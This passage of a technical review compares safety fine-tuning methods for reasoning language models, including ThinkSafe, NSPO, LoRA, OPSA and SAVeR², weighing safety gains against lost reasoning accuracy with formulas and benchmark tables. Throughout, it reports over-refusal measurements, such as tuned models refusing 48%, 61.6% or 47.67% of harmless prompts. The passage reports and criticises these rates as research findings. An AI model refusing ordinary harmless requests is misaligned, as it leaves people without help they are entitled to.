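The correlation is weak evidence about the cause, because low similarity may be a symptom of the damage. A model that gets a problem wrong or refuses to answer will also write something unlike its old correct solution. The second series is more convincing because the researchers changed only the data. But besides differing in style, the rewritten versions are presumably longer and more varied than DirectRefusal, which repeats one short thought a thousand times.

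Before tuning, s1.1-7B answered every harmless XSTest question, and after tuning on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 it answered about half. Tuning on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of its answers that were safe to 89.3%, but the model then refused 48% of the harmless questions. The published over-refusal scores appear to cover only models tuned on the original data, so it is unknown whether rewriting the data reduces these refusals.

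Lee and colleagues have the model write the safety examples from scratch. Their method, ThinkSafe, adds text to each harmful prompt that identifies the prompt as harmful and instructs the model to refuse. The model answers harmless prompts as usual. A safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without the added text.

They give a mathematical reason to prefer a model's own answers. Suppose the classifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's answers to some prompt. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$ be the model's own distribution of answers after removing the rejected ones. Any distribution $q$ that contains only accepted answers then satisfies

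$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=-\log\alpha+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}\big]$$

The first term is unavoidable, and is about 0.69 if the classifier accepts half the answers. The second term is zero only when $q$ is the model's own filtered distribution, so examples from a model that answers differently add to the drift. ThinkSafe's answers to harmful prompts don't quite reach the minimum, because the instruction to refuse changes how the model writes. However, the formula describes only the training data, not the model trained on it.

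On Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe lowered average reasoning accuracy only from 64.87% to 64.39%. Harmful answers on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 52.66% to 28.74%, while refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. SafeChain, whose answers come from a larger model, reduced accuracy to 60.93%. It also made the model less safe overall, with harmful answers on StrongReject rising from 36.10% to 57.51%. But STAR-1's examples also come from a larger model, and they left accuracy at 65.02%, so training on another model's examples doesn't always damage reasoning, at least with LoRA, which Lee and colleagues used for every method.

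### Updates that disturb other abilities

Safety training can also reduce accuracy because the model uses the same weights for other tasks. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, which restricts safety updates to directions that leave general tasks unchanged. NSPO resembles OrthAlign's projection, but it protects general abilities instead of an earlier stage of preference training.

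A hypothetical network unit has weights $(3,1)$ and outputs the inner product of its weights and its input. It outputs 5 when a mathematics problem gives it the input $(1,2)$, and 3 when a harmful request gives it the input $(1,0)$.

Suppose safety training would add $(4,3)$ to the weights. The output for the harmful request would rise from 3 to 7, as intended, but the output for the mathematics problem would also rise, from 5 to 15. NSPO removes $(2,4)$, the part of the update that points along the mathematics input, and keeps the remaining $(2,-1)$. The weights become $(5,0)$, so the mathematics output stays at 5 and the output for the harmful request rises from 3 to 5, half the intended increase.

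The null space of an input is the set of updates that leave its output alone. For a whole layer with weight matrix $W$, Niu and colleagues collect the inputs that 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code produce, and make them the columns of a matrix $K$. An update $\Delta$ is harmless to those examples if $\Delta K=0$, because then

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

Real inputs spread over so many directions that few updates, if any, satisfy this exactly. NSPO therefore also permits directions that the general examples hardly use, those where $KK^{\top}$ has an eigenvalue below a small threshold. This threshold controls a trade-off between safety and performance. Raising it improved safety but reduced general ability more, while collecting more general examples had the opposite effect.

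NSPO trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. A safety classifier scores the answers. NSPO's projection replaces the usual KL penalty.

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with Safe RLHF, MoCAN, PeCAN, and two methods that mix general data into safety training, BFPO and W-DOOR. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure harmful answers, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in mathematics and coding. All figures are percentages:

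| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 7.50 | 34.15 | 75.44 | 27.55 | 13.37 |
| | Safe RLHF | 41.34 | 44.77 | 51.71 | 13.20 | 8.96 |
| | PeCAN | 8.83 | 12.79 | 59.36 | 21.19 | 11.44 |
| | MoCAN | 6.83 | 36.45 | 74.98 | 26.80 | 13.34 |
| | W-DOOR | 2.81 | 30.46 | 71.11 | 20.11 | 12.68 |
| | BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 78.32 | 28.10 | 13.13 |
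| | NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 76.42 | 27.10 | 13.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 13.83 | 41.88 | 81.65 | 74.80 | 24.07 |
| | Safe RLHF | 32.25 | 37.95 | 75.28 | 44.63 | 21.84 |
| | PeCAN | 18.48 | 45.42 | 82.87 | 75.20 | 23.57 |
| | MoCAN | 17.83 | 41.33 | 81.65 | 75.50 | 24.16 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.51 | 15.00 | 57.85 | 37.15 | 22.23 |
| | BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 83.85 | 74.55 | 24.36 |
| | NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 81.96 | 75.05 | 24.05 |

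NSPO changed accuracy on these three tests by less than a point while greatly reducing harmful answers. BFPO preserved accuracy at least as well on most of them but was much less safe.

Most of the comparisons are between models that are not equally safe. MoCAN and PeCAN left Qwen about as accurate as before, but also about as harmful, so any loss of accuracy from making the model safer had little chance to appear. Safe RLHF made both models more harmful on HarmBench. That looks like a failed run or unsuitable training data, and it is little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by becoming safer. The fairest comparison is with W-DOOR on Qwen. It matched NSPO on HarmBench and was somewhat safer on SORRY-Bench, but scored 24 points lower on GSM8K and 38 points lower on MATH.

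An ablation tests the explanation more directly by keeping the training algorithm the same and changing how the updates are restrained. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but considerably reduced their general ability. Adding the penalty restored most of that ability but removed much of the safety. NSPO achieved both safety and general ability, so the direction of the updates seems to matter as well as their size.

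However, these are ordinary chat models, and the experiment does not show that the projection would protect a long chain of reasoning. The main results include no test of over-refusal. NSPO lowered Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval's everyday requests from 96.15% to 93.23%.

### Low-rank safety tuning

LoRA restricts the weight updates without measuring which directions other tasks use. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried it because ordinary fine-tuning seemed to change far more than safety requires. When they trained all the weights of a 14B DeepSeek reasoning model for safety, the change in most layers had a stable rank of 40 to 100. Stable rank is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix has a substantial effect. Earlier studies had suggested that refusal depends on one or a few directions.

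Rank-1 LoRA adds a multiple of $BA$ to a weight matrix, where $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. For any input, this shifts the layer's output only along $B$, by an amount that depends on one feature of the input.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained DeepSeek reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the dataset that reduced reasoning accuracy most in *Safety Tax*. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their accuracy in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to its original level. Accuracy fell slightly in some cases, such as coding for the 14B model, and rose in some for the 7B model. LoRA updates of rank 1 were enough to achieve this. Training only the middle third of the 14B model's layers worked nearly as well as training all of them.

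Each model was saved and tested after every pass through the training data, so the plots show accuracy across a range of safety levels. This compares the methods more fairly than testing only the final checkpoint of each. However, the tests covered only safety and reasoning, not over-refusal.

Low-rank tuning doesn't prevent over-refusal. When Lee and colleagues used LoRA with DirectRefusal, Qwen3-1.7B lost less than a point of accuracy. But like the 4B model, it refused far more harmless questions, and its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 61.6%.

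Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory, based on a linear model that learns a base task and then a second one. Let $r$ be the LoRA rank, $r_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the rank the second task needs, and $d$ the intrinsic dimension of the base task, again measured by stable rank. If $r$ is at least $r_{\mathrm{ft}}$, the loss on the base task is, apart from a negligible term, at most

$$C\,\frac{r-r_{\mathrm{ft}}}{d}$$

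where $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. With three ranks to spare, the bound is about 19% of $C$ when $d=15.5$ and 2.5% when $d=118.5$. A complex ability such as reasoning should therefore tolerate a badly chosen rank better than a simple one. The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on perpendicular parts of the input, so it assumes away some of the conflict it is supposed to explain.

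One experiment is consistent with the theory. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and instruction following when used to tune Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The paper's explanation is that instruction following is a simpler ability, but the model was also smaller and from a different family.

Low-rank tuning doesn't always protect reasoning models either. When Li and colleagues trained R1-7B on SafeChain with LoRA, its mathematics score fell by about 17 points. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. Its accuracy didn't fall, but its scores on three safety tests stayed exactly the same, so it had apparently learned nothing about safety. When they used QLoRA to train the same model on DGR's rewritten examples instead, it gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and its accuracy was 59.2%,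 slightly higher than before safety tuning.

That result suggests the first two explanations are compatible. Unfamiliar examples require large changes, and full fine-tuning can make them anywhere in the model's weights. Either familiar examples or restricted updates can limit the damage. But this is only one run, and Xie and colleagues did not report whether this model over-refuses.

Another way to restrain updates is to pull the weights back towards their starting values. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) does this with evolution strategies, which test 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step and move its weights towards those that score best. The score rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals of harmful ones. With 30 training prompts, the method made VibeThinker-3B safer and largely kept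 its accuracy on MATH-200. The study doesn't isolate the benefit of this method over GRPO.

### Copying fixed answers

Fine-tuning on fixed answers may reduce accuracy even if the model wrote them itself. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this training gives every token in an answer equal weight, although only a few determine whether the model refuses. They used 500 harmful prompts to compare a reasoning model with a copy that had been given a safety instruction. The two models differed most over the first ten tokens of the response and much less after the thirtieth. They also differed strongly on particular words, such as "Sure" and "Here".

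In OPSA, the model writes its own answer during training. A frozen copy of the model, given a hidden safety instruction, reads the same text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, so it mainly corrects the tokens where the two differ. For harmless prompts, the copy is instructed to be helpful instead.

Fu and colleagues measured how often each instruction turned an unsafe answer from the frozen copy into a safe one. For each of three models, they compared training with three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. A more successful instruction always produced a less harmful model, without more over-refusal.

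A comparison of OPSA with ThinkSafe covered five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods used the same source of prompts and trained all the weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of copying better than most studies do. OPSA balanced safety and reasoning better, with the largest gains on the smallest model in each of two families (8.85 points on R1-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B). This supports the view that copying itself does some damage.

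Other work on the same technique has found problems. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 80% of the training signal comes from about 8% of the tokens, and that unrelated differences in style distort general abilities. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) finds that a model given safety rules defaults to short, cautious answers, which a student model may then learn to produce.

SAVeR² replaces most of the supervised training with reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues begin with a short supervised warm-up on 100 harmful prompts. A stronger model supplies the answers, which assess the request, refuse it and suggest an alternative. They then choose training prompts of medium difficulty for the model being trained. They discard prompts on which it nearly always succeeds, since it has little to learn from them, and sample the rest mostly around a target difficulty. With randomly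 chosen prompts, training did not stabilize.

In the last stage, the model earns rewards for assessing safety in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice. GPT-4o assigns these rewards using written guidelines, although Sun and colleagues call them verifiable. Only the mathematics and coding problems mixed into the training have answers that a program can check.

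SAVeR² also projects its updates. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ that of the reasoning loss. The corrected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min\big(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle\big)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If the safety and reasoning gradients agree or are perpendicular, the formula leaves the safety gradient unchanged. If they conflict, it removes only the part of the safety gradient that would increase the reasoning loss, whereas NSPO removes every part that would affect performance on its protected inputs, for better or worse.

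The table lists average safety, then average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. PPO and GRPO here use a single reward for safe responses.

| Training | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.98% / 45.94% | 44.03% / 65.50% | 65.80% / 73.35% |
| STAR-1 | 78.23% / 43.45% | 82.77% / 61.46% | 87.22% / 68.70% |
| PPO | 77.95% / 44.09% | 83.50% / 62.10% | 75.85% / 72.21% |
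| GRPO | 79.16% / 44.21% | 78.65% / 61.75% | 82.07% / 72.49% |
| SAVeR² | 82.66% / 47.39% | 92.80% / 64.82% | 94.28% / 73.84% |

SAVeR² was the safest method at every size, and its average accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original. But R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%.

The PPO and GRPO rows are a better test of whether imitation causes the loss in accuracy, since neither method imitates fixed answers. On R1-7B, accuracy fell by 3.4 points with PPO and 3.8 with GRPO, about as much as the 4.0 with STAR-1. On R1-14B, it fell much less than with STAR-1, but the resulting models were also less safe. Avoiding imitation was therefore not enough to prevent the loss.

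SAVeR²'s ablations on R1-7B suggest that its other protections help preserve accuracy. Without the mathematics and coding problems, the model's MATH-500 score fell from 93.06% to 90.60%, and its LiveCodeBench score from 33.73% to 30.13%. Without the projection, the scores fell to 90.60% and 32.53%, respectively. These differences are small, with each MATH-500 drop equal to about 12 of 500 problems, and safety didn't improve in either case.

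Over-refusal is a larger problem for SAVeR². The R1-7B version with the headline safety scores above refused an average of 47.67% of harmless prompts across three tests, compared with 4.67% for the original model. Sun and colleagues also trained a version using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 22.33% of the harmless test prompts, but its average safety on WildJailbreak and StrongReject fell from 98.99% to 96.05%.

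SAVeR² also raised the share of responses with safe reasoning from 37.98% to 72.99% in the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on a test that checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.63% to 85.29%, but this is little evidence of whether the largest model kept its ability in mathematics or coding.

### SACPO and reasoning models

None of these studies applied SACPO to a reasoning model, and the other groups that tested it used ordinary instruction-following models. The closest evidence comes from Niu and colleagues, who trained a baseline from Llama3-8B-Instruct using DPO on safety labels alone. This is much like skipping SACPO's first stage and starting from a public chat model.

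That model's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 34.15% to 14.83%, but its GSM8K score fell from 75.44% to 62.55%. Training on the same dataset's helpfulness labels lowered the GSM8K score more, to 59.97%, so the safety labels can't be the main cause. The fixed answers in that dataset came from other models, which fits the mismatch explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only about a point on GSM8K in each run, but the safety run did not make it safer on HarmBench.

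SACPO's KL penalty covers only the safety prompts, so it does little to preserve performance on mathematics. Without changing SACPO's loss, a developer could collect safety comparisons between the target model's own answers, or use LoRA in the second stage. These studies did not test whether either change would preserve a reasoning model's accuracy.
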